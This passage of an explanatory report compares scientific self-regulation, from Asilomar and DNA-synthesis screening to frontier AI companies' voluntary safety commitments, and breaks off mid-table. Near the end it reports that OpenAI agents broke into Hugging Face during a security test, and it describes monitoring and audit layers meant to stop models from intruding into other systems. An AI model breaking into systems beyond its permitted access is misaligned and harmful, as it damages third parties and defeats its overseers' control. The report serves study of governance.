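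The other violation was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave new genes to two patients with the inherited blood disease beta-thalassaemia, one in Italy and one in Israel. A UCLA committee had spent a year considering his proposal for a related experiment on patients with sickle cell disease and had not yet decided. It later rejected the proposal because it wanted more tests on mice first. The Israeli committee that approved his plan had asked specifically whether it fell under the NIH Guidelines. His written plan did not include recombinant genes, but he used them, and he told the Israeli doctors only after returning home. He said the recombinant genes would make the treatment more likely to work without adding risk.

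UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief while it investigated, according to the Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980), and he later resigned the post. NIH withheld $162,283 due on one grant and put conditions on his others. For three years, anyone at NIH who reviewed a relevant proposal from him also received the report on what he had done. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalties in 1982. Cline had paid for the treatments with non-federal money and given them abroad, but the Guidelines still covered him because his university received NIH funds, and NIH had also supported the early stages of the work.

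Two known violations in twenty years is a very good record, and Cook-Deegan called it a success. But the count includes only violations that came to light, which often depended on outsiders. A journalist exposed the UCSF case, a campaign group raised the Harvard one, and NIH wrote to UCLA about Cline after receiving information from outside. Later evidence suggests that less dramatic breaches were common. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, NIH asked researchers running similar trials to check their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 to NIH when the Guidelines required it. Biologists seem to have followed the dramatic prohibitions much better than the duty to report.

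### Was Asilomar self-regulation or self-protection?

People disagree about whether the Asilomar rules were good, even if most biologists followed them. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site in February 2025, described three competing accounts to its participants. In one, Asilomar is a model of scientists taking responsibility. In another, it needlessly disrupted good research. In the third, an elite excluded everyone else to escape regulation.

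The third account dates from the conference itself. On the third day, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The group called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited one member of the group, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not come, and they declined to invite the junior colleague he suggested instead.

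They had also ruled out any discussion of biological weapons. Many people thought a 1972 treaty had settled the matter. Soviet scientists attended, and one of them told the meeting that science could remain undivided in a politically divided world. Their government was then setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Rules about laboratory containment would not have stopped the programme, but the omission shows how much of the danger the Asilomar agreement left out.

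Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the lasting product of Asilomar was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He thinks self-government may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. The participants' motives give this view some support. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* cites participants who feared heavy legislation and thought their own guidelines were the quickest way back to the laboratory.

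Defenders can reply that a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. The scientists delayed their own work before anyone had been hurt, when no government was asking them to. The rulemaking that followed was also more open than the conference. Fredrickson, as NIH director, put non-scientists on an advisory committee, invited groups such as Friends of the Earth to its meetings, and answered public comments in writing. From 1979, a third of the main NIH committee was to come from outside science. Cook-Deegan credited the system's survival partly to this openness and partly to NIH's willingness to revise the rules as evidence came in.

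The evidence on distrust is mixed. In the years after Asilomar, several cities passed their own rules or temporary bans, so the conference did not reassure everyone. But the bills in Congress failed, and by 1980 newspapers were writing more about new medicines than about escaped microbes. Hurlbut's claim is about the following decades and is much harder to test, because many other things also affected trust in science during that time.

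None of the feared organisms appeared, but nobody could have known this in 1974, and the experiments that showed it took place under the rules. It is therefore fairer to criticize NIH for taking until the end of 1978 to relax the rules than to criticize Asilomar as needlessly strict.

The anniversary meeting had more than 300 participants, including students, artists and social scientists as well as biologists. The organisers did not seek a single agreement. Participants drafted separate statements, called "entreaties", each of which needed the support of a tenth of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). They published 27. The meeting was not a failure, but it shows that the wider participation critics wanted makes it harder to agree on one set of rules. The 1975 meeting could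 produce one in four days partly because Berg had chosen who attended.

### Synthetic Biology 2.0 and the vote that never happened

In May 2006 synthetic biologists met in Berkeley, California, for the Synthetic Biology 2.0 conference. Researchers at the university there had drafted security measures for the whole community to vote on. The measures would have pressed every gene-synthesis company to screen its orders, set up a confidential hotline for biologists worried about an experiment, and affirmed a duty to report dangerous behaviour.

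Before the meeting, the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technologies, coordinated an open letter from more than 30 civil society organisations rejecting the plan. They objected, much as Science for the People had, that the people who stood to gain from a technology should not write its rules, and they called for public debate and government oversight. The organisers dropped the vote and circulated a draft declaration for comment, but no rules were ever adopted, so nobody could be punished for breaking them.

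The campaigners were only part of the difficulty. By 2006 anyone who could order DNA and follow a published method could do some synthetic biology, and many of these people would never attend a conference. A vote in Berkeley would not have bound anyone who was absent, and no funder had promised to enforce it. Screening DNA orders came closest to succeeding, and it needed the fewest people. A few gene-synthesis companies formed their consortium in 2009 and agreed to do it.

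### The H5N1 pause

By the end of 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. At the height of the dispute over publishing these results, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause from 20 January 2012. It covered any work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

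The signatories extended the pause until 23 January 2013, and none is known to have broken it. Very few laboratories had the viruses, the expertise and the expensive containment needed for this work, and the leading ones had signed. The signatories also gave up less than it might seem, because both teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. Critics complained that the signatories decided by themselves when to end the pause.

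Governments and funders were involved from early on. The signatories lifted the pause only for countries that had settled their own rules, and asked scientists in the United States, and US-funded scientists elsewhere, to keep waiting. A few weeks later, the US government announced its review process for funding such work.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. This pause lasted about three times as long as the researchers' voluntary one, until the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in December 2017. The National Academies describe most US biosafety and biosecurity policy as reactive, written after an accident, an outbreak or a crime. The researchers' pause was unusual because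 it came before anyone outside a laboratory had been hurt.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Scientists had warned against editing human embryos to start a pregnancy well before anybody did it. In March 2015, 18 of them, including the 1974 signatories Berg and David Baltimore, strongly discouraged any attempt. That December, the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it would be "irresponsible" to go ahead until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Neither statement carried a penalty. A 2017 report by the US science academies made the warning less clear by setting out conditions under which trials might one day be acceptable.

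In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene that many strains of HIV need in order to infect cells. He used CRISPR, a cheap editing tool that thousands of laboratories had. Any of them that could work with a fertility clinic might have attempted the same thing. The warnings were less than four years old when a single person defied them, as the unilateralist's curse would predict for such a large group.

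He had told several American scientists about his plans or about the pregnancy. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none of them made it public, and they had no agreed body to tell. One weakness of relying on reputation for enforcement is that people can strongly disapprove of a colleague and still think it is someone else's job to intervene.

The penalties came from his employer and the state. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that his team had forged ethics documents. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but set no punishment. China made doing so a crime in an amendment that took effect in 2021.

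### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and natural DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists concluded that nobody should make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts.

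Nobody could make a mirror cell then, and the group thought that it was at least a decade away. The signatories included people who might have tried. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards one but, like Berg in 1971, stopped after specialists in another field explained the danger.

In 2025 scientists discussed the proposal at several meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June. They largely agreed that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but disagreed about how early to stop the research. Mirror-image proteins could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would help produce them cheaply but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a chemist in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued that the research should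 continue.

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life among the reasons for its Doomsday Clock setting, and noted that governments still had no plan for it. Existing laws may also be inadequate. The National Academies' 2026 report on synthetic cells found that biosafety rules were not written for cells assembled from non-living parts, which is one likely way to make a mirror bacterium. The report also found that some of these cells fall under chemical safety rules instead.

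The agreement has held so far, but this is weak evidence because no one has been able to break it. It has a better chance of lasting than most because the signatories acted before anyone had a career, a company or a patent that depended on the work. It will be seriously tested if mirror-image drugs become profitable and the tools for making them become common.

### Small groups or paymasters?

| Attempt | Who could do the work | Penalty behind the rule | What happened |
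|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | A handful of laboratories | None in the US; a research council's ban in Britain | Held for seven months |
| NIH Guidelines, from 1976 | Eventually thousands of laboratories | Loss of NIH funding | Mostly held; two known violations by the 1990s, then hundreds of missed reports |
| Synthetic Biology 2.0, 2006 | A large, open field | None | Vote dropped |
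| H5N1 pause, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | None at first, then funders' reviews | Held for a year |
| Warnings on edited babies, 2015 | Potentially thousands of laboratories | None attached to the warnings | One scientist ignored them |
| Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | None yet | Untested |

Limits held only when few people could break them or a funder could punish violations. The two attempts that met neither condition failed. This fits the theory that reputation is enough to restrain a few laboratories, while a large field needs someone who can impose penalties. But there are only six cases, and having few people involved was not the only restraint in the two voluntary pauses. A research council backed the 1974 pause, and governments were writing rules during the 2012 pause.

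Research on human embryos also shows a clear limit of relying on funding rules alone. From 1980 the US government had no board to approve grants for research on in vitro fertilisation, so federal money was unavailable. Scientists who depended on federal grants mostly complied, but the research continued in private clinics, which paid for it with patients' fees. Congress's technology advisers concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the research. Officials and politicians were responsible for the ban, and many researchers thought it unwise.

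Private companies followed the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA even though NIH could not cut off their funding. Cook-Deegan attributes the general respect for the rules at first to real concern about the hazard, and later to fear that one breach could turn the public against the research. Companies also had a commercial reason to comply, because the Food and Drug Administration had been instructed to approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. People seem to follow the rules of a funder that doesn't pay them when their field accepts the reason for the rules and another body whose approval they need also requires compliance.

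The size of the prize may matter as much to self-regulation as the number of people. Ullrich's group was trying to be first to clone the insulin gene, Cline was the first known scientist to try recombinant DNA in patients, and He wanted to produce the first gene-edited babies. Cook-Deegan thought scientists would have breached the Guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or had looked scientifically weak. In his comparison, racing drivers will hold their places for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. The two voluntary pauses that held lasted seven months and a year.

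## How do rules reach amateurs, startups and laboratories outside the agreement?

Someone who engineers bacteria in a garage has no NIH grant to lose and may never have heard of Asilomar. This hobby hardly existed before the 2000s, but it became practical as the price of DNA fell and struggling biotechnology companies sold their used equipment on eBay. In 2008 Jason Bobe, who worked for the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Mackenzie Cowell, who worked for iGEM, started DIYbio.org, a website and message board for "do-it-yourself" biologists.

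### The amateurs' code of ethics

In 2011 DIYbio.org held two meetings to write a code of ethics. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and people from six North American groups met in San Francisco in July, according to DIYbio's *Codes*. Each group wrote its own draft, with ten principles in Europe and seven in North America. Both drafts include open access to biotechnology, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. Most of the principles are one sentence long, such as "Adopt safe practices" for safety.

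Neither draft sets a penalty for breaking it. The Europeans promised to remain accountable for upholding theirs, but did not say to whom. According to DIYbio's *Code of Ethics*, the drafts were aspirational, and nobody has formally revised them since 2011.

Penalties would have been hard to introduce. Notes from July 2011 on the hobbyist site diyhpl.us include the objection that a few people meeting in private could not represent a community that mostly talked online. The writer predicted that DIYbio.org would split if the code became mandatory. DIYbio.org's founders had never made it a formal organisation, so they had no membership to revoke.

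### What the amateurs were doing

Meanwhile, journalists were writing about home-made epidemics. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, surveyed amateur biologists online from January to March 2013 to find out what they actually did. In *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) reported answers from 359 people, roughly a tenth of the 3,000 to 4,000 amateurs they thought were active. Most respondents (82%) lived in the United States, and 19% had a doctorate.

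Only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home. Respondents could name several places, and 46% used a community laboratory, 35% a hackerspace (a shared workshop, often for electronics) and 28% an academic, company or government laboratory. In the previous two years, 45% had put a gene into bacteria, but only 13% had synthesised one. Of the 210 people who answered a biosafety question, twelve had worked at level 2, where the material calls for more care than an open bench allows, most of them with human cells.

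The survey is better evidence about typical amateurs than about unusual ones. Grushkin's team found people through the DIYbio message board, online forums and community leaders, so anyone working in secret was unlikely to answer. The true share working only at home is probably higher than 8%. The people behind the survey also had an interest in the result, since Grushkin had helped found Genspace and Bobe advised on the questions. The field was changing quickly too, as a third of active participants had joined in the second half of 2012.

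The amateur biologists surveyed were less hostile to regulation than many people assumed. Three-quarters opposed more government oversight at the time, but only 57% opposed it for the future. Some thought amateurs should follow the same rules as universities, and others wanted rules for organisms and equipment but not for people.

### The FBI and iGEM

Amateurs had reason to be wary of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). In 2004 its agents searched the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, after paramedics noticed laboratory equipment there. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case only in 2008.

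By 2011 the FBI was inviting amateurs to conferences. Grushkin and colleagues reported that most directors of US community laboratories now knew an agent they could call, and that agents had learned what an ordinary community laboratory looks like. The scientists who heard about He Jiankui's plans in 2018 had no such contact. But a contact helps only if somebody in the laboratory notices a problem and is willing to report a fellow member.

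iGEM has more power over its participants, because it can disqualify a team. Teams must describe their organisms and laboratories on safety forms. They may freely use organisms and genetic parts on an approved list, but must ask iGEM's safety reviewers before using most others. They may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Millet, one of the survey's authors, later ran this programme. Nouri, in *Synthetic biology and the new culture of responsibility*, gives the example of an FBI agent, Edward You, who spoke to the teams in 2015.

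iGEM's review reaches each year's new students. But most teams belong to a university that already has safety rules, and iGEM loses its power over them once the competition ends.

### The self-experiments of 2017

In October 2017, in front of an audience at a San Francisco conference, Josiah Zayner injected his arm with DNA meant to edit a muscle gene. Zayner is a biophysicist who founded The ODIN, which sells gene-editing kits. The same month Tristan Roberts, a programmer with HIV, injected himself on a live Facebook broadcast with an untested gene therapy from the startup Ascendance Biomedical. Neither man reported any benefit.

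In November 2017 the Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapies or kits for people to use on themselves was illegal. A 2019 California law required sellers of gene therapy kits to state that the kits are not for self-administration. Both measures targeted sellers, who are easier to find than customers. German officials had been stricter in January 2017, reminding hobbyists that they could be fined up to €50,000 for genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory.

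The amateurs' code could not have settled whether Zayner had done wrong. He was open about what he did, wanted the public to have access to the technology, and put only himself at risk. The code's three-word principle about safety was the only one that clearly counted against him.

The best evidence that the code affects anyone's conduct comes from Sundaram's interviews with amateurs. Several community laboratories post the code on their websites, and many of these require members to follow it. Some also interview applicants or require people to work in pairs. In 2020 leaders of these laboratories and safety specialists published a shared biosafety handbook.

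This shows that some laboratories took the code seriously, but not that it made them safer. Careful people may have been the most likely to adopt it, and interviewees had reason to describe their laboratories favourably. There seems to be no published comparison of accidents or practices before and after a laboratory adopted the code. The code probably has most effect where a director can refuse someone access, but more than half of the respondents to the 2013 survey didn't use a community laboratory.

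### Journals and funders

A community laboratory is a gatekeeper for a few dozen people, but biology has other gatekeepers, such as journals, that reach many more. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed to change or reject papers if the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society. This gives them some power over academics, whose careers depend on publishing.

Journal editors see a paper only after the experiment is over, and an author they reject can try another journal or post the work online. Editors are also reluctant to censor science. The US advisory board that recommended redacting the H5N1 work reversed itself in March 2012, and the journals published both studies in full. Amateurs and companies depend on journals much less. Many amateurs would rather publish on a blog, and a startup may keep its methods secret. Gorman, in *Patent Office as Biosecurity Gatekeeper*, suggested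 using patent examiners to reach amateurs who hope to make money, but this would miss anyone who doesn't want a patent.

Funders can intervene before research begins, and their rules can bind people they don't fund. The NIH Guidelines apply to privately funded work at institutions with NIH grants, and since 2013 they have also covered synthetic DNA. In 2014 the federal government used the same method for research whose results others could misuse. According to the National Academies, this policy applied to seven kinds of experiment and a fixed list of pathogens and toxins.

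This approach misses startups that take no federal money, most community laboratories, and foreign laboratories without American grants. It also misses dangerous work on organisms not on the list. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan how to limit dangerous pathogen research that receives no federal funding.

### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees can examine work more closely than a funder in Washington, because their members can visit the laboratory and talk to the researcher. They can also reach some startups that take no federal money. A landlord who rents out laboratory benches can require every tenant to submit its work to a committee, and Boston and Cambridge require a committee by law. Genspace set up its own advisory committee of professors and biosafety officers, which its directors consult about unfamiliar projects.

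Outside such places, a private company or a person working at home may never have a committee review their work. Committees also focus mainly on whether an experiment is safe for laboratory staff and neighbours, and are less likely to ask whether somebody could misuse the result.

Each committee controls only its own institution, and there are more than a thousand committees, so a determined researcher may look for a more lenient one. Martin Cline treated his patients abroad while his own university's committee was still deliberating.

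### The companies that make DNA

DNA suppliers reach more kinds of people than the other gatekeepers, because university laboratories, startups and amateurs all buy from them. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*, about 50 companies sold gene-length DNA around 2010, mostly in the United States, Germany and China.

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a DNA synthesis company in Washington state, began screening orders after the anthrax letters of 2001. Software compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens, and a human expert investigated close matches. The company found many orders for pathogen genes, nearly all for vaccines or basic research, but no customer with bad intentions.

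Other companies adopted their own methods, and some refused to screen at all. In 2006 Blue Heron and six other firms formed a group to agree on a common approach. The group worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and gradually stopped operating. In 2007 five German companies formed another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and began to draft a code of conduct.

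In 2009 gene-synthesis companies disagreed over whether to keep paying human experts to check orders. The two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed replacing the experts with software that checked orders against a fixed list. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who was helping to write the IASB's code, thought one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs. In a news report that year, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he called the dispute a "race to the bottom".

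The race did not happen. Other firms objected that the cheaper method would catch less, and its supporters had backed off by September. In November the IASB finished its code, which required an expert to assess every match. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quoted Maurer as hoping that the "war" would be over if enough companies signed.

Several large companies would not sign. GENEART and Blue Heron disliked leaving technical details to a panel of experts who did not answer to the companies. Two weeks later they joined DNA2.0, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five companies held more than 80% of the world market. They agreed to screen every order in full, to have an expert review matches, to refuse orders for an infectious virus or working toxin on the US government's list, and to keep records for at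 least eight years.

The rival codes were nearly identical in substance. The IASB had let any interested company help write its code, while the five large firms wrote theirs in secret, so smaller suppliers feared they would have no say in later changes. The small group of firms could agree more quickly but was less representative.

Both codes were stricter than the screening the US government proposed that month. Its draft guidance told companies to flag an order only if the DNA most closely matched an entry on a government list that left out the SARS virus. Some of the industry's rules were stronger than official US policy, according to *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*.

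Competitors had selfish reasons to be this careful. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012) models suppliers that, after a disaster, may face lawsuits from victims and regulation so harsh that their customers' businesses collapse. The second danger fits Olson's argument about shares. If the five firms split their 80% of the market equally, each would bear about 16% of the loss from a collapse. The other 45 or so would each bear less than half a percent on average, so they had much less reason to pay for screening.

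The largest gap in the system is that a buyer whom the consortium refuses can try a company outside it, so one careless supplier reduces everyone's safety. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which good screening should have caught. The companies also had to decide whether to sell to amateurs with no institution behind them, a question the government had not settled in 2010.

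### Horsepox

In 2017 the public learned that a small team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada had made horsepox virus from DNA it had bought by mail. Horsepox is not known to endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. Critics feared that the work would help somebody recreate smallpox. Evans hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and he argued that governments needed to accept that such viruses could be made this way.

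Each gatekeeper either had a chance to consider the project or had no authority over it. GENEART, a founder of the consortium, supplied the DNA. The customer was a well-known virologist at a university, and horsepox was not on the US government's list, so an honest check of the buyer and the sequence gave no reason to refuse. Tonix, a small American drug company, paid for the work, so the US government's funding reviews did not apply. The team told Canadian regulators in advance, but the World Health Organization suggested in a report that the regulators may not have fully appreciated the project's significance.

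Journals were the last check on the horsepox synthesis. *Science* rejected the paper, partly because reviewing its security risks would have been a burden. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after a committee there decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then, the public had known for six months that the synthesis was possible.

Nobody in this case broke a rule or hid anything. The supplier's job was to spot suspicious customers, and the regulators looked at laboratory safety. No one had the job of deciding whether the experiment was a good idea, so the decision fell to the team and the company that funded it. This is how the unilateralist's curse works, whether or not Evans was right about the benefits.

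The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has proposed closing this gap by requiring approval for all high-risk projects and letting suppliers ship certain DNA only to customers who can prove they have that approval. Reviewers would judge the projects, and suppliers would enforce those decisions on anyone who ordered the DNA. This would work only if the definition of high risk were broad enough to include a virus like horsepox, which the existing lists left out.

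### Counting the right actors

The organisers of the 2006 Berkeley conference and the DNA suppliers both wanted companies to screen orders from the same large field. The organisers failed, but the suppliers succeeded because five companies could agree on a protocol and apply it to most of the world's orders, including those from people who had never heard of it. Self-regulation therefore depends on the number of actors at the point of control, which may be much smaller than the number in the field. In AI, the few companies that supply advanced chips and cloud computing are in a similar position.

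Grushkin and colleagues warned in 2013 that mail-order DNA companies would stop being a point of control once amateurs could make long stretches of DNA at home. Manufacturers already sell benchtop machines that make short pieces. If these machines become cheap and can make whole genes, every laboratory that owns one will be able to make its own genes instead of ordering them, and screening will depend on the few companies that build the machines.

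## What have the frontier AI companies agreed to, and have they kept to it?

The United States has few frontier AI companies, about as many as the DNA suppliers that formed a consortium in 2009. Since 2023, AI companies have signed four sets of voluntary promises and founded one industry body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all five.

| Agreement | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
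| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, publish their risks |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4, later 6 | Develop and share safety practices |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Set limits on risk, and don't build or release a model that exceeds them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
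| Paris call, November 2026 | 10, with the leaders of six countries | Disclose risks, allow independent testing, be able to shut models down |

None of these agreements includes a penalty for breaking it. US consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public, which might cover a broken promise, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

### The promises of 2023

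Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The text had eight commitments. Signatories would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, and guard their models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

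The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to companies well behind the leaders. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covering the same issues took effect. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association founded the same month, publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to put a safety framework into practice. In October 2023 it announced a fund of more than $10 million, from its members and philanthropic donors, for outside safety research. The fund was about a quarter of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The Forum is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a regulator and does not punish members.

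### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two members separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

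OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. The average score for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either.

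Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some may protect their weights well but choose not to disclose how. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security without helping thieves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

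These scores measure what companies published, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether signing changed how companies behaved. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would get the same points as one that started testing because of its promise.

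The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This appears to support the hypothesis that small groups keep their promises better. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, but only because the July group included the Forum's members. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

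Joining the Forum directly earned companies some points, because one question was about whether they belonged to a body that shares information about risks, but that question is worth only 3.3 percentage points and the gap is 33. A better explanation is that the commitments suited the Forum's members, which train large models and can afford staff to write about safety. Several of the other signatories mostly build products on models that someone else trained. The scores are therefore weak evidence that belonging to a small group changed companies' behaviour.

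### A promise to stop

Of the companies' written commitments, those made in Seoul went furthest. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, and four more joined later. Three of the twenty, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, are Chinese. Each company promised to decide how much risk of severe harm was intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model came close to that level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk down.

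This is the closest the AI companies have come to the biologists' moratoria, but each company chose its own stopping point, whereas Berg's group in 1974 named the experiments that everyone should stop.

The companies were also supposed to publish their policies by 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories that month. Ten had not publicly met every part of the promise, six of the sixteen got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. By November 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The eight that had not included the three Chinese signatories.

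A published policy can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's policy highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods.

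A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. All twelve policies are public, so any of the companies could copy the others' best practices. They had not done so, perhaps because the practices are expensive or because a precise policy would limit what they could do later. Stelling and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

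### Promises the companies can rewrite

A company can avoid breaking its own policy by changing it. Evaluators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The index is the closest 2026 successor to the White House scores, though it covers companies' general conduct rather than one set of promises. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and information from the companies. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Anthropic did best with a C+, that no company got an A in any category, and that Mistral came last. Mistral, which had not answered the institute's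 survey, objected that the criteria did not suit developers of open-weight models. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades depend on its reviewers' judgement, so they are a rougher guide than Wang's yes-or-no questions.

Companies don't always announce which safety commitments they remove. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety policies, covers the revision in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. It announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention that one.

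There can be good reasons to change a rule. NIH relaxed its Guidelines too, but it had new evidence about the hazard, and outsiders could comment on the changes. An AI company can revise its policy alone and for any reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the companies' voluntary commitments as failing four of six tests of good governance, including accountability, because the same company defines safety, judges whether it has met the definition and interprets the results. It also credits several companies with delaying or restricting a release after their own tests, so the commitments have had some effect.

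### The White House accord

The dangers had become real by the time of the next agreement. In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

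The accord is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

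These are common methods of corporate control, and they could catch a careless engineering team. They are less likely to stop a company whose leaders want to take a risk, because the company chooses its own auditor and there is no shared method of testing. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

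On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA reported the White House's account of the meeting, which lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
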